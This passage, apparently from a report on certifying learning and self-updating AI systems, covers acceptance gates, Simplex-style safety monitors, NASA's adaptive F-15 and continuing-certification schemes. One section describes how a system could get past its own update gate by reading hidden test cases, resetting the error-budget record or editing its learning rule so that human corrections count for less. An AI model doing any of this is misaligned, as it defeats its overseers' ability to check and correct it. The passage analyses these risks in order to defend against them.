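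Scrivens lists several exceptions. The main impossibility result applies if the permitted error rate falls like a power of the step number, but it can fail for some slower schedules. It also doesn't apply if safe and unsafe changes are fully separable, and may not apply if the system can choose only from a discrete set of changes. For a short series of changes with a generous error budget, a classifier may be good enough.

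Classifying and proving also differ less than they appear to, because a distance check is itself a rule that sorts changes into two groups. It can avoid errors because the verified region contains no unsafe changes, so the overlap assumption doesn't hold there. Avoiding errors therefore depends on whether the gate can recognise a region that contains only safe changes.

### The experiments with language models

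Scrivens tested 18 classifier gates on a simulated robot controller with 240 adjustable numbers, and none limited total risk while allowing unlimited improvement. One network classified its training examples perfectly and still accumulated more than 50 expected false acceptances. But most of these gates had a fixed threshold, and any gate with a constant error rate eventually exceeds any limit on total risk, so these failures don't add much to the theory.

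The proving gate made no errors on the same controller. For controllers with up to 17,408 weights, Scrivens could calculate the bound $L$ mathematically, but the permitted region was about 300 times narrower for the largest than for the smallest. For bigger models, Scrivens estimates the bound from sample changes and applies a safety factor, so the gate no longer strictly proves anything. Estimates can also fail in small systems. When Scrivens added obstacles to a simulated robot arm, the gate wrongly accepted six changes out of 400 in one of five runs.

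In the test with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, Scrivens trained an add-on with 147,456 weights and defined "safe" as a perplexity below 32.6, twice the value after training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. All 50 random changes inside the permitted region were safe by this definition, and the gate accepted 35% of safe changes overall. But 50 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%. Low perplexity also has little to do with safety as most people understand it, because a model that predicts text well can still explain how to make a poison.

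A test on a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, came closer to a real safety requirement. Scrivens fine-tuned it for 200 steps and ran a full check with adversarial prompts whenever the weights left the permitted region. With 10 prompts, the model passed all 42 checks. With 50 prompts, it failed 20 of 49 checks and did not meet the safety requirement at the end. Scrivens treats this as evidence that the distance check works with any safety test, since it accepted about three-quarters of the steps in both cases. The result is less reassuring for an assessor, because the gate was meant to keep the model safe and the 10-prompt test missed the problems.

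### Average scores and rare harm

Most of these gates certify an average score on a fixed set or distribution of tasks. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't limit catastrophic losses. Suppose an update raises a general assistant's average score by 2 points, but also makes it recommend a fatal drug dose once in 10,000 answers. If a fatal answer counts the same as any other wrong answer, these errors lower the average by only 0.01 points. The net gain is still 1.99 points, so a good gate will accept the update.

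The maker could count a fatal answer as 1,000 times worse than an ordinary mistake, which would make the update a clear loss. But the formula for the sample size assumes scores between 0 and 1, so the maker has to divide every score by 1,000, and a real gain of 2 points shrinks to 0.002. The first test then needs 59 billion cases instead of 59,000. Sharper tests would need fewer, but still enough to observe the rare event.

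A separate safety test is more practical. Before each installation, the gate could require a run of trials without a dangerous answer, using the same shrinking error levels. To keep the chance of ever installing a version that fails more than once in 10,000 uses below 5%, it would need about 37,000 clean trials at the first test and 77,000 at the tenth. Running that many is possible if a computer can recognise a dangerous answer. The test doesn't help with dangers that nobody thought to test for, or when real users ask different questions from those in the test.

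### Keeping the gate out of the system's reach

Every statistical guarantee above assumes that the system can't change the gate. Wu and colleagues call the part that must stay out of the system's reach the "protected verification layer". It includes the scoring program, access to the test cases, the code for the statistical test and the record of how much of the error budget remains. A system that could read the test cases in advance could learn the answers. If it could reset the error-budget record before every test, each candidate would face the lenient first level of 2.5%, and the chance of accepting at least one of 20 useless changes would be 40%.

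The Gödel machine is allowed to replace the rule that accepts or rejects its changes because its proof covers the consequences of doing so. Test results can't justify such a replacement, because a higher score on retina photographs is evidence of how well the new version reads photographs, not of whether a rewritten rule would reject a bad update next month.

A gate whose code is protected can still accept unsafe changes if it measures too little. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* describes a learner that responds both to rewards for its task and to human corrections. If it gradually edits its learning rule so that corrections count for less, its task performance may stay the same or even improve. A gate that checks only task scores would accept each of these edits, and people would discover the problem only when they tried to correct the system. The paper proposes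 testing how strongly a system still responds to a batch of corrections. A gate could include this test, but the batches would also have to stay hidden from the system.

Researchers also haven't shown that the gates withstand a system that tries to get past them. Scrivens lists the lack of tests with adversarial changes as a limitation, and most of the changes in those experiments were random or came from ordinary training. Until someone runs such tests, an assessor has to examine the access controls as carefully as the statistics. The assessor also has to reassess the gate whenever its maker changes the score, the source of the test cases or the code.

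## Keeping a learning component inside a fixed safety boundary

An acceptance gate has to detect everything harmful about an update before installing it. Control engineers often avoid this problem by leaving the learning component uncertified. They add a simple, fixed component that can override it at any moment, and the assessor certifies the fixed component and its ability to intervene. The learning component can then change as often as every second without affecting the certificate.

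### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which its designers intended for changing systems from the start. *Evolving dependable real-time systems*, by Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, presents it as a way to upgrade dependable systems while they are running, despite the bugs that new commercial components inevitably contain.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with two sorting programs, a slow one proved correct and a fast one that engineers can't verify. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange a list but not add, delete or alter items, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, and would still be correct if a person replaced the fast program.

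In a moving vehicle, there is often no way to check whether a command is correct. Simplex checks where the command would lead instead, in a cycle that repeats many times a second:

1. The untrusted controller, which may be learning, proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts the state that the command would produce.
3. If the trusted controller could still recover from that state, the system carries out the command.
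4. If not, the trusted controller takes over.

Let $R$ be the set of states from which the trusted controller can keep the system safe. If the system starts in $R$ and the monitor allows only commands that keep it there, then by induction it never leaves $R$. The proof doesn't depend on how the untrusted controller chooses its commands, so retraining that controller can't invalidate the proof. But the monitor has to switch to the trusted controller while recovery is still possible, which may be well before anything looks wrong.

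Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify: faults in the untrusted part do not corrupt the trusted parts, the trusted parts run on time, and the trusted controller works correctly despite the faults around it. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. It has a sophisticated normal controller and a simpler second one based on the 747's control laws, which had been in use for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions where the older laws can keep it stable.

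### A car that brakes in time

Suppose a learning controller sets the speed of a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The brakes can slow the car by at least $b = 5$ m/s², and the engine can speed it up by at most $a = 2$ m/s². The monitor checks the gap at short intervals. If a check triggers braking, the brakes are fully on within $\tau = 0.5$ seconds of the previous check.

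At a steady speed, the car would cover 10 metres in that half second and another 40 while braking. But the learning controller might accelerate as hard as it can until the brakes take over, so the monitor has to allow for

$$D = v\tau + \tfrac12 a\tau^2 + \frac{(v + a\tau)^2}{2b} = 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 \approx 54.4 \text{ metres}.$$

At each check, the monitor lets the learning controller continue only if the gap is larger than $D$ for the current speed. Otherwise, the monitor brakes. When it does, the gap at the previous check was larger than the distance the car could cover before stopping, even if the controller took the worst possible action between the two checks. The car therefore stops in time regardless of how the controller was trained.

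To show by testing that the controller fails less than once in 10,000 uses, an assessor would need about 30,000 failure-free trials of every version. With the monitor, the assessor tests the brakes, the sensor and the monitor, and doesn't have to repeat those tests when the controller changes.

The guarantee depends entirely on the assumptions about those parts. If one of them is wrong, the car can hit the obstacle at considerable speed:

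| What goes wrong | Worst-case speed at impact |
|---|---|
| On a wet road, the brakes manage only 3 m/s² | 48 km/h |
| A computing delay doubles $\tau$ to one second | 44 km/h |
| The sensor overstates the gap by 5 metres | 25 km/h |

The assessor could assume a wet road at all times, but the car would need a gap of 84 metres at this speed and would brake needlessly early on dry days. If another car pulls in 30 metres ahead and stops, no monitor can prevent the collision by braking, so the certificate has to state how other vehicles may move.

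### Certifying the use instead of the AI

In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, a paper for the European reliability conference ESREL, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) apply this reasoning to AI that keeps learning in industrial plants and vehicles. They argue that engineers try too hard to make the AI itself safe, which restricts what it can do, when they could often build a system that stays safe even if the AI fails. The monitor does not rely on the AI's internal workings, so it makes no difference whether the AI keeps learning.

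Some plants, such as nuclear power stations, already have a safety system that is separate from the ordinary controls. Engineers can add AI to those controls if they show that it can't interfere with the safety system. Bad decisions by the AI may cause more shutdowns, but that is a reliability problem, and reliability usually requires much less rigorous evidence than safety.

Other systems rely on their ordinary controls for safety. Engineers then have to show that the monitor will hand over to the old controls before the system becomes unsafe, that the old controls can keep it safe from that point, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make them fail. Winther and Fredriksen think this is often feasible, depending on how fast the system can change state. A large tank of water that heats up over an hour gives the monitor far more time than a car does.

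Their paper contains no experiments, and its car example makes sensing look easier than it is. The example suggests that radar or laser sensors with simple rules are enough to avoid collisions. But a car that brakes hard for every drifting plastic bag is also dangerous, and telling a bag from a child may take a neural network. The safety guarantee would then depend on a learned component. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* also recommends a Simplex layer, but warns that errors in perception carry over into the system's model of its surroundings. A monitor that relies on this model can make the same mistakes as the controller it supervises.

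### NASA's adaptive F-15

An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its trusted controller has to keep flying it. In 2006, NASA flew a modified F-15 with a neural network that learned during flight how to compensate for failures. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, describes the flights. Engineers simulated the failures by altering the feedback to the canards, small surfaces ahead of the wings, or by locking one side of the tail in place.

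The network ran on a single processor with no backup. NASA's main worry was a "hardover", in which a fault moves a control surface rapidly to one side and holds it there. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, explains how the team built monitors to switch the network off and return to the conventional control laws.

The first monitor used fixed limits on quantities such as acceleration. In a simulated hardover that pitched the nose up, it switched the network off at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll, the sideways acceleration never reached the limit, so the monitor left the network on, although the engineers considered the motion unacceptable. Neither limit marked the last point at which the conventional laws could still recover well, although both looked reasonable as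 signs of danger.

The team kept these limits but added a second monitor, which checks the network's commands instead of waiting for the aircraft to respond. It lets commands change quickly within a narrow window that moves slowly. If a command keeps pushing in one direction, the monitor limits how fast it can change and stops the learning. If a pitch command keeps pushing for another tenth of a second, the monitor switches the network off. With the second monitor, the same simulated fault produced a peak of about 2.3 g.

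The engineers also wanted a monitor for the forces on the airframe. Bomben and colleagues report that the model of these forces needed more memory than the flight processor had, and that in hindsight it wasn't accurate enough either. The team instead limited the flights to manoeuvres in which it predicted the forces would be safe.

In the air, the new monitor caused no false alarms during normal flying, though it switched the network off a few times when pilots flew aggressively. A fixed boundary can keep a learning controller from doing harm without making it useful, and the benefits of this network were less clear. The pilots rated the aircraft for pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response get out of step. With the altered canard feedback, one pilot's rating in formation flight improved from 4 to 1 when the network was on. With part of the tail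 frozen, the other pilot's rating for pitch worsened from 2 to 5 during target tracking. Burken, Hanson and colleagues later reported in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that the earlier flights had shown little or no improvement for failed control surfaces.

### Obstacles to certifying adaptive flight control

*Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008), a NASA study, found that the FAA had certified no adaptive flight control system for civil airspace. Ten years later, *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* (Nguyen, 2018) reported the same for commercial airspace. Airliners do switch between stored settings for different speeds and altitudes, but engineers test each setting in advance.

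Certification in aviation assumes that engineers can specify and verify correct behaviour before the aircraft flies, but a controller that learns develops part of its behaviour in the air. *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) and *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), two studies for NASA and the FAA, identify this as the basic difficulty. Wilkinson and colleagues found it extremely difficult to say how the existing software rules apply to adaptive systems in general, but possible for one specific system.

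Jacklin sees the critical gap as the lack of a reliable way to verify that the learning reaches the right answer in time. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a controller will eventually settle down after a disturbance, but these proofs don't show how quickly. They also rely on a model of the aircraft that may no longer be accurate after damage. Exhaustive simulation is difficult because testing every combination of ten quantities with five values each takes almost 10 million runs.

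Jacklin suggests either narrowing what the controller has to do or monitoring it in flight. Nguyen also lists monitoring tools among the gaps, because engineers have to know what to monitor and what the readings mean. The F-15's first monitor shows how hard that can be.

With Simplex, engineers don't have to prove that the learning succeeds, because the aircraft is safe even if the learning fails. In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, Rushby finds this attractive as a way to make healthy aircraft more efficient. An aircraft may need as many as 30 sets of control settings, and engineers have to certify each one. Instead, a few crude but safe controllers could provide the boundary, with an adaptive controller fine-tuning inside it.

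Rushby is much more sceptical about damaged aircraft, which are a main reason for wanting adaptive control. The trusted controller assumes an intact aircraft, so after serious damage it may be the wrong one to hand over to. Somebody or something would then have to remove the boundary, but Rushby thinks an automatic switch would be impossible to certify and that pilots would never use a manual one. NASA's test pilots didn't face this problem, because the failures were simulated and switching back gave them a healthy aircraft.

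### When a safe controller can't learn enough

A safety boundary can also prevent the learning it was meant to make possible. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) studies controllers that don't know which of several conditions they are in and have to be safe in all of them. If an action would be dangerous in one of those conditions, the controller needs evidence ruling out that condition before it takes the action, so it can't rely on evidence that the action itself would produce.

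One of Saligrama's examples is a device that may be healthy or worn. In each round, the controller chooses a command $u$ between 0 and 1 and gets that much output. If the device is worn, the command also uses up $u^2$ of a limited heat margin. The sensor reads $u$ for a worn device and 0 for a healthy one, plus random noise. Suppose the margin is 4, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and there are 10,000 rounds. A controller that assumes the device is worn can use a command of 0.02 in every round, for a total output of 200, while a healthy device could deliver 10,000.

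Strong commands give clear readings but use up the margin, while weak commands save the margin but are lost in the noise. In Saligrama's measure of evidence (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), the controller can collect at most

$$\frac{\text{margin}}{2 \times \text{noise variance}} = \frac{4}{2} = 2$$

units before it exceeds the worn device's limit, however long it waits. Keeping the risk of overheating a worn device below 1 in 10,000, while almost always recognising a healthy one, takes about $\ln 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$ units. With only 2, no controller can exceed the limit on more than about 28% of healthy devices. Its average output on a healthy device is therefore below 3,000, less than a third of what the device could deliver.

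Saligrama's braking example is a more favourable case because braking as hard as possible is both safe and informative, and the controller can repeat it. The controller's average loss per round, relative to one that knew the true conditions, shrinks towards zero. The car above could similarly learn from its own stops how well the road grips and then follow at 54 metres instead of 84. But if the monitor used that estimate, the estimate would become part of the safety boundary, and the assessor would have to certify how the car learns it.

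### Hazards that no monitor can measure

A fixed boundary works if trusted sensors can measure how close the system is to harm, and if a trusted fallback can still prevent the harm when the monitor steps in. It also needs a monitor that the learning component can't alter or delay. Many narrow physical systems meet these conditions, but being narrow isn't enough:

| System | What a monitor can check | Trusted fallback |
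|---|---|---|
| Car approaching an obstacle | Gap and speed | Full braking |
| Pump for painkillers | Amount of drug per hour | Stopping the flow |
| Aircraft with a damaged wing | Attitude and acceleration | Often none that suits the damage |
| Retina software | Nothing that reveals a missed disease | A specialist |
| Medical adviser | Nothing that reveals bad advice | Refusing to answer, which can also do harm |

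In another of Sha's examples, patients press a button on a pump to give themselves morphine. Nobody can verify what a patient will do, but the whole device still has to be certifiably safe. A limit on the hourly dose can make it safe because the danger is the amount of drug, which the pump can measure. If the same patient asks a chatbot how much morphine to take, the danger depends on what the answer means, who reads it and what they do next. The retina software has a similar problem, although its task is narrow, because a monitor that could recognise every disease the software missed would itself be a better version of the software.

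Deception is even harder to put a boundary around. Whether a statement deceives depends on what is true, what information the system had and what the listener comes to believe. A monitor would have to assess all three, so it could hardly be the simple, fixed component that makes Simplex convincing. Unlike a car approaching an obstacle over several seconds, a single sentence can also mislead someone without any warning in the sentences before it.

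A general-purpose model can still drive the car if the monitor controls the brakes. The certificate would then cover collisions with obstacles ahead, but not what the model tells its passengers.

Even a good boundary relies on assumptions that may stop being true. Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, point out that certification often assumes a fixed, finite list of hazards that engineers can identify in advance. They propose that a system check during use whether it is still within the limits of its certificate. For example, if a sensor that should report 20 times a second slows to 10, the system can stop relying on it or alert its operator. A sensor that reports on time but gives wrong distances is harder to catch and, for the braking car, more dangerous.

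## Renewing the certificate while the system is in use

A system that checks its own limits, as Fisher and colleagues propose, can raise an alert when a sensor slows down, but somebody still has to decide whether its certificate should stand. Supporters of continuing certification want assessors to make that decision throughout a system's life. They treat a certificate as a judgement on the evidence so far, so new evidence can widen or narrow what it covers, or end it. A change to the system is then a reason to review the evidence, but it doesn't end the certificate by itself.

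### Permission that grows with the evidence

Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth*, describe "dynamic certification", in which an assessor first approves a system for limited uses under strict conditions. For example, a drone might at first fly only in rural areas by daylight. If it performs well, the assessor can add night flights or busier areas, and can withdraw permissions if performance gets worse or a new risk appears. Medicines regulators already work similarly when they approve a drug for a narrow use and extend the approval as evidence of its safety builds up.

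Bakirtzis and colleagues recommend testing in three stages when nobody can guarantee a system's safety in advance. Engineers developing a delivery robot, for example, would start with formal models and simulations, move to a controlled site such as a closed-off part of a city, and end on ordinary streets. At the controlled site, they would deliberately create situations in which the robot is likely to fail, to find out where it stops working. This approach needs clear thresholds for widening and narrowing the system's permission to operate.

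*ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal from the company Wybe Labs, suggests thresholds for robots. Each permission would cover one robot doing one kind of task at one site, and would start as provisional. For a fairly independent robot in a care home, it would become "earned" after at least 400 supervised hours, with at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours and no unresolved injuries or near misses. A minor injury or near miss would automatically suspend the permission, and an injury that needs treatment would revoke it. Evidence from an institution would not count towards permission to work in a private home.

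The proposal also limits a robot's independence according to how it learns, which is a sensible compromise between banning learning and ignoring it. A frozen robot, or one whose updates pass through a gate, can reach the highest level of independence the proposal allows. A robot that learns on site can reach only the level below, and one that learns from a whole fleet normally stays under supervision.

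The 400-hour trial is too short to establish that a robot meets the limit. The limit allows one intervention in that time, but a robot that needs 0.75 interventions per 100 hours, three times the limit, would still have one or none in about 20% of such trials. Showing a rate below 0.25 per 100 hours with 95% confidence takes about 1,200 hours without any intervention. Eide and Holt accept that nobody has validated their thresholds. Monitoring after the trial would catch some of the robots that passed by luck, but by then they would be working with less supervision.

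### Keeping the safety case current

If the certificate changes with the evidence, the safety case behind it has to change too. Lee and colleagues propose versioned safety cases, updated with new results from tests and monitoring. Independent assessors would check each version, and a registry would store the approved ones so that auditors could trace what changed.

Keeping the document up to date is not enough, because readers also need to know when one of its claims has stopped being true. Each claim therefore needs an indicator that somebody measures, a threshold, and an action that follows if the indicator crosses it. Part of a safety case for the retina software might look like this:

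| Claim | Indicator | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The certified version is in use | Digital fingerprint of the weights | Any mismatch | Restore the certified version |
| The mix of cameras keeps misses within 10% | Share of photographs from the older camera | 20% | Send older-camera photographs to specialists |
| Misses on the newer camera stay near 5% | Missed eyes among 500 cleared photographs that specialists re-read each month | 6 | Suspend the certificate and investigate |

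The 20% threshold follows from the miss rates used earlier, 5% on the newer camera and 30% on the older one, since $0.8 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 10\%$. Clinics can count cameras every day without knowing which patients are ill, so this count can warn them before the overall miss rate passes the limit. But the threshold holds only if the two miss rates haven't changed, so specialists still have to look for missed eyes directly.

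ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), a specification from a European standards body, turns this idea into a procedure. Every requirement needs at least one metric and a stated frequency of measurement, and the assessor has to justify each pass mark by the system's intended use. Software collects the measurements, compares them with the pass marks, and repeats the assessment whenever the maker deploys a new model. If the results fall outside the limits, the system's conformity status is revoked or adjusted.

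The specification also addresses models that a supplier updates without notice. The assessment of the finished product can automatically query the supplier's own assessment results, so a problem with the supplied model can affect the product's status. This works only if the supplier takes part and reports honestly. Makers can also assess themselves under this method, in which case "continuous conformity" is a continuous declaration by the maker, not a third-party certificate. ETSI presents the method as a way to meet the aims of the EU's AI Act, but the Act doesn't require it.

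### Certifying the maker

Continuous auditing collects evidence about the product. Regulators have also tried assessing the companies that make changing products, on the theory that a company with good practices will release good updates.

The FDA's Pre-Cert pilot, which began in 2017, appraised software companies on matters such as patient safety, cybersecurity and how they monitored their products. It explored whether a good appraisal could shorten the review of each device. In its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the agency concluded that the approach was not practical under existing law.

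Many of the obstacles were legal. Only nine companies took part, because US agencies need special approval to collect the same information from ten or more. The FDA could formally use the approach only for a route to market meant for novel devices, so it had few devices to study. It couldn't make participants supply information that the law didn't already require. Any special conditions it set for a participant's device would also have applied to similar devices from companies outside the pilot.

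But new legislation alone would not have been enough. The FDA found that appraising a company could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It had not worked out which low-risk devices could rely on an appraisal alone. The early appraisals also had no fixed criteria, so their results were too vague to support regulatory decisions. The agency still thought appraisals could shorten reviews by covering the practices that all of a company's products share. It learned more from measurements, such as the number of defects or withdrawn releases, than from written procedures.

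Vehicle regulators assess both the manufacturer's process for updating software and the vehicle itself. UN Regulation No. 156 requires a manufacturer to hold a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its software update management system. Even with this certificate, the manufacturer has to check whether each update affects anything that the vehicle's approval covers and, if so, go back to the approval authority.

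On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers need a safety management system and a safety case, and must keep monitoring and reporting how their vehicles perform on the road. The drafts relied more on these elements than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. This should make it easier to keep a changing system's approval up to date, but it also makes approval depend more on the judgement of whoever reviews the safety case.

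A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 covers only whether an organisation's system for managing its AI work meets the standard. ISO/IEC 42006 sets the rules for the bodies that issue these certificates, according to *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), from the Estonian standards organisation EVS. These bodies can also withdraw a certificate. *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from India's accreditation board, NABCB, makes them responsible for decisions to suspend a certificate or reduce its scope.

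An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, like any process certificate, doesn't show that a particular version of a product is safe. A hospital can reasonably take it as a sign that somebody at the company is responsible for finding and correcting faults, but the hospital would still need test results for the version it uses.

### Testing again at set intervals

Some newer schemes re-test the product on a fixed schedule. One is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Its certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only with technical tests at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from Fin, which sells customer service agents. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists quarterly outside evaluations for harmful answers, such as high-risk advice or deception, and for answers outside the agent's scope. According to the auditing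 firm Schellman, the tests use thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents. Schellman gathers the audit evidence, but the company behind the standard runs the technical tests and issues the certificate.

UL Solutions, a product-testing company, issued its first certificates for AI-enabled products under its own UL 3115 requirements in March 2026. The trade site AI CERTs reports that the certificates last three years, with a surveillance visit each year. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* require independent assessments at least once a year. Under the companion *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, auditors should check whether the provider bases the frequency and depth of its audits on each model's risks. Basing audits on risk makes more sense than using one interval for everything.

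| Scheme | What it covers | When assessment happens | What can end or suspend approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent | At least every 3 months | Missing the required tests |
| UL 3115 | A product with AI in it | Every year | A product change or a failure to meet the requirements |
| ETSI's method | An AI system | At a set frequency, and with each new model | A result outside its limits |
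| Eide and Holt's proposal | One robot, task and site | Continuously | An injury, a near miss or a poor record |

A quarterly test suits an agent that changes a few times a year. If the maker changes the model, instructions or tools every week, about 13 versions go into service each quarter and the test covers only one of them. A buyer should ask which version the last test covered and what the maker has changed since. Testing after each significant change, as in ETSI's method, suits a changing system better than testing on fixed dates.

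### AEGIS and retrained medical models

Afdideh and colleagues designed AEGIS, the system behind the sepsis experiment described earlier, to make two separate decisions each time new data arrive. One is whether to release the newly retrained version. The other is whether the version already in use is still safe. For the new version there are four possible decisions, and the main conditions in the sepsis experiment were as follows:

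| Decision | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Reject | The version finds fewer than 65% of sepsis cases |
| Clinical review | It finds fewer than 66%, or falls more than 1.5 points below the first model |
| Conditional approval | It performs well enough, but the new data differ somewhat from the old |
| Approve | It passes every check |

A separate alarm goes off if the version in use performs badly on the new data, or if the new data differ greatly from the old.

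Over 11 rounds, AEGIS approved eight versions and reached each of the other decisions once. The researchers had designed the last five rounds to produce particular decisions, so the results show that the rules work as written, but not how well they would detect an unplanned problem. In one round, a version that found 70.2% of sepsis cases went to clinical review because it was 2.1 points below the first model. In the next round, AEGIS approved a version that found 69.7%, because the alarm had gone off for the version in use and AEGIS then drops the comparison with the first model. This rule relaxes the test just when the data have changed most, although a failing model does make a replacement more urgent.

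A further test used real data from two hospitals. The researchers calculated a drift score, which measures how far a batch of patients differs from a reference group at the first hospital, and checked whether they could use the score to identify batches from the second.

| Patients in each batch | Batches from the second hospital that triggered a warning |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0% |
| 200 | 11% |
| 500 | 100% |

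No batch from the first hospital caused a false warning. But a hospital with 100 such patients a month would wait about five months for a reliable warning. This delay comes mostly from the threshold, because the scores separated the two hospitals perfectly even with 100 patients. A lower threshold for small batches could give a much earlier warning. The score also depends only on the inputs, so it would not show that a new treatment had changed which symptoms come before sepsis if the measurements as a whole looked much the same.

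Afdideh and colleagues also tried AEGIS on a model that outlines brain tumours in scans. They scored each version from 0 to 1 on how closely its outlines matched the correct ones. AEGIS rejected the first two retrained versions, approved the next five and rejected the last five, which all scored below the latest approved version's 0.742. If the rules had tolerated a loss of just over 0.019 per update, AEGIS would have approved all five, and the score would have slipped to 0.698 in small steps, which is the bio-creep that Feng and colleagues warned about.

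The rejected versions were not clearly worse for new patients. On incoming scans they scored between 0.90 and 0.93, compared with 0.892 for the last approved version on an earlier batch. The batches differ, so these scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, testing on a fixed set can lead to rejecting a version that works well for current patients.

Both experiments used old data, no hospital relied on the results, and the researchers chose the thresholds for illustration. AEGIS is a useful design for keeping decisions consistent and on record, but the experiments don't yet show that a regulator could rely on such decisions to renew a certificate.

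### Harm before the warning

Monitoring can't react to a fault until the fault has shown itself, and by then it may have hurt someone. Suppose the assessor withdraws a certificate after $k$ failures, reports take $d$ days to arrive, and people use the system $u$ times a day with a failure probability of $p$ per use. The expected number of failures before withdrawal is about

$$k + u\,p\,d.$$

If a system fails once in 10,000 uses, the limit is three failures and reports take 30 days to reach the assessor, a system with 1,000 uses a day causes about six failures before the assessor withdraws the certificate. At 100,000 uses a day, it causes about 303. Starting with few users, as dynamic certification recommends, prevents nearly all of this harm, but it can't prevent the three failures that trigger the withdrawal, even if each one is a death.

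A small release also produces evidence slowly. At 1,000 uses a day, the third failure comes after about a month on average. At 100 a day, it takes about 300 days, and the assessor may have widened the permission by then because nothing had gone wrong.

Defenders of monitoring can reply that it doesn't have to wait for harm. Near misses and human interventions are usually more common than injuries, and a change in the mix of cameras can show up before the miss rate passes its limit. This is a good reply for hazards that build up through visible steps, but a much weaker one for failures without precursors, such as a wrong drug dose in an otherwise normal answer. Assessors also need evidence that a precursor predicts the harm in time, which the limits in the first monitor on NASA's F-15 did not do.

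### What a provisional certificate is worth

It is hard for a hospital to plan next year's eye clinics around the retina software if the certificate could end at any time. Frequent monitoring makes this worse because it produces false alarms. Suppose clinics photograph 10,000 eyes a month with the newer camera, 1,000 of them diseased. Specialists re-read 500 of the photographs that the software cleared, and the software is suspended if they find six or more diseased eyes. If the miss rate triples from 5% to 15%, they will find that many in that month's sample about 83% of the time. But even if the miss rate stays at 5%, they will find that many in about 6% of months, so the rule would suspend sound software roughly once every 16 months.

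Raising the threshold from six to eight missed eyes reduces false suspensions to about one in 11 years, but it also reduces the chance of catching the tripled miss rate in the first month to about 57%. Re-reading more photographs would improve both figures but take more of the specialists' time. An investigation before suspension would also help, if patients can safely wait for its result.

Ordinary certificates are also provisional, since assessors can suspend them, and buyers still find them useful. A continually renewed certificate can be more informative if it gives the current version, the date of the latest evidence and the size of the smallest fault the monitoring could detect. Without that last figure, renewal may mean only that the monitoring was too weak to find a fault. The hospital also needs to know what happens if the certificate lapses, because there may be no safe version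 to fall back on, as in the last round of the sepsis experiment.

### Harms that monitoring can catch in time

The retina software is a favourable case because its misses can be found later. If its miss rate triples, it misses about 100 more diseased eyes in a month, but the clinics still have the photographs, so specialists can re-read them and recall the patients. Diabetic eye disease usually develops over months or years, so treatment can still help most of these patients.

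Sepsis can kill within days, so monitoring that finds a fault after a month protects later patients but comes too late for those whose missed diagnoses revealed it. Whether this delay is acceptable depends on how many patients are at risk before the warning, and on whether doctors would have done better without the software.

For some harms, even an immediate warning comes too late. One of ETSI's worked examples is a support assistant that might leak personal data. An auditor can count the leaks and revoke the assistant's status, but cannot undo the disclosure. Similarly, an operator cannot prevent an aircraft crash by restoring the previous software version after a bad update has caused it. Monitoring misses other harms entirely, for instance when someone follows bad medical advice from a chatbot at home and never connects it with their illness. For harms like these, the assessor needs strong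 evidence of safety before release, or a fixed safeguard that prevents the harm whatever the system does.

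## Whether a general system can be certified while it is held fixed

It is easiest to gather strong evidence before release for a version that won't change afterwards. If the retina software stays fixed, an assessor needs only a sample of photographs and a specialist's verdict on each one. But people use a language model for many purposes its maker never considered, so the assessor has to work out what to test even when the model is frozen.

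### Checking every possible input

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but an assessor usually has to judge only one program. Melo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that AI systems certain to halt avoid this difficulty. If such a system also accepts only a finite number of inputs, an assessor can in principle run it on each one and check the result. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that this works in principle for any one finite system held fixed, but not for all finite systems at once.

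That objection rests on a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 about first-order logic, the standard formal language for describing objects and the relations between them. It shows that no algorithm can always determine whether a first-order statement is true of every finite collection of objects. Since these collections can describe computers of any size, no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property holds on all of them. This limit matters for a guarantee meant to cover future hardware or versions. The theorem doesn't rule out certifying one named version, because that certificate doesn't have to cover any others.

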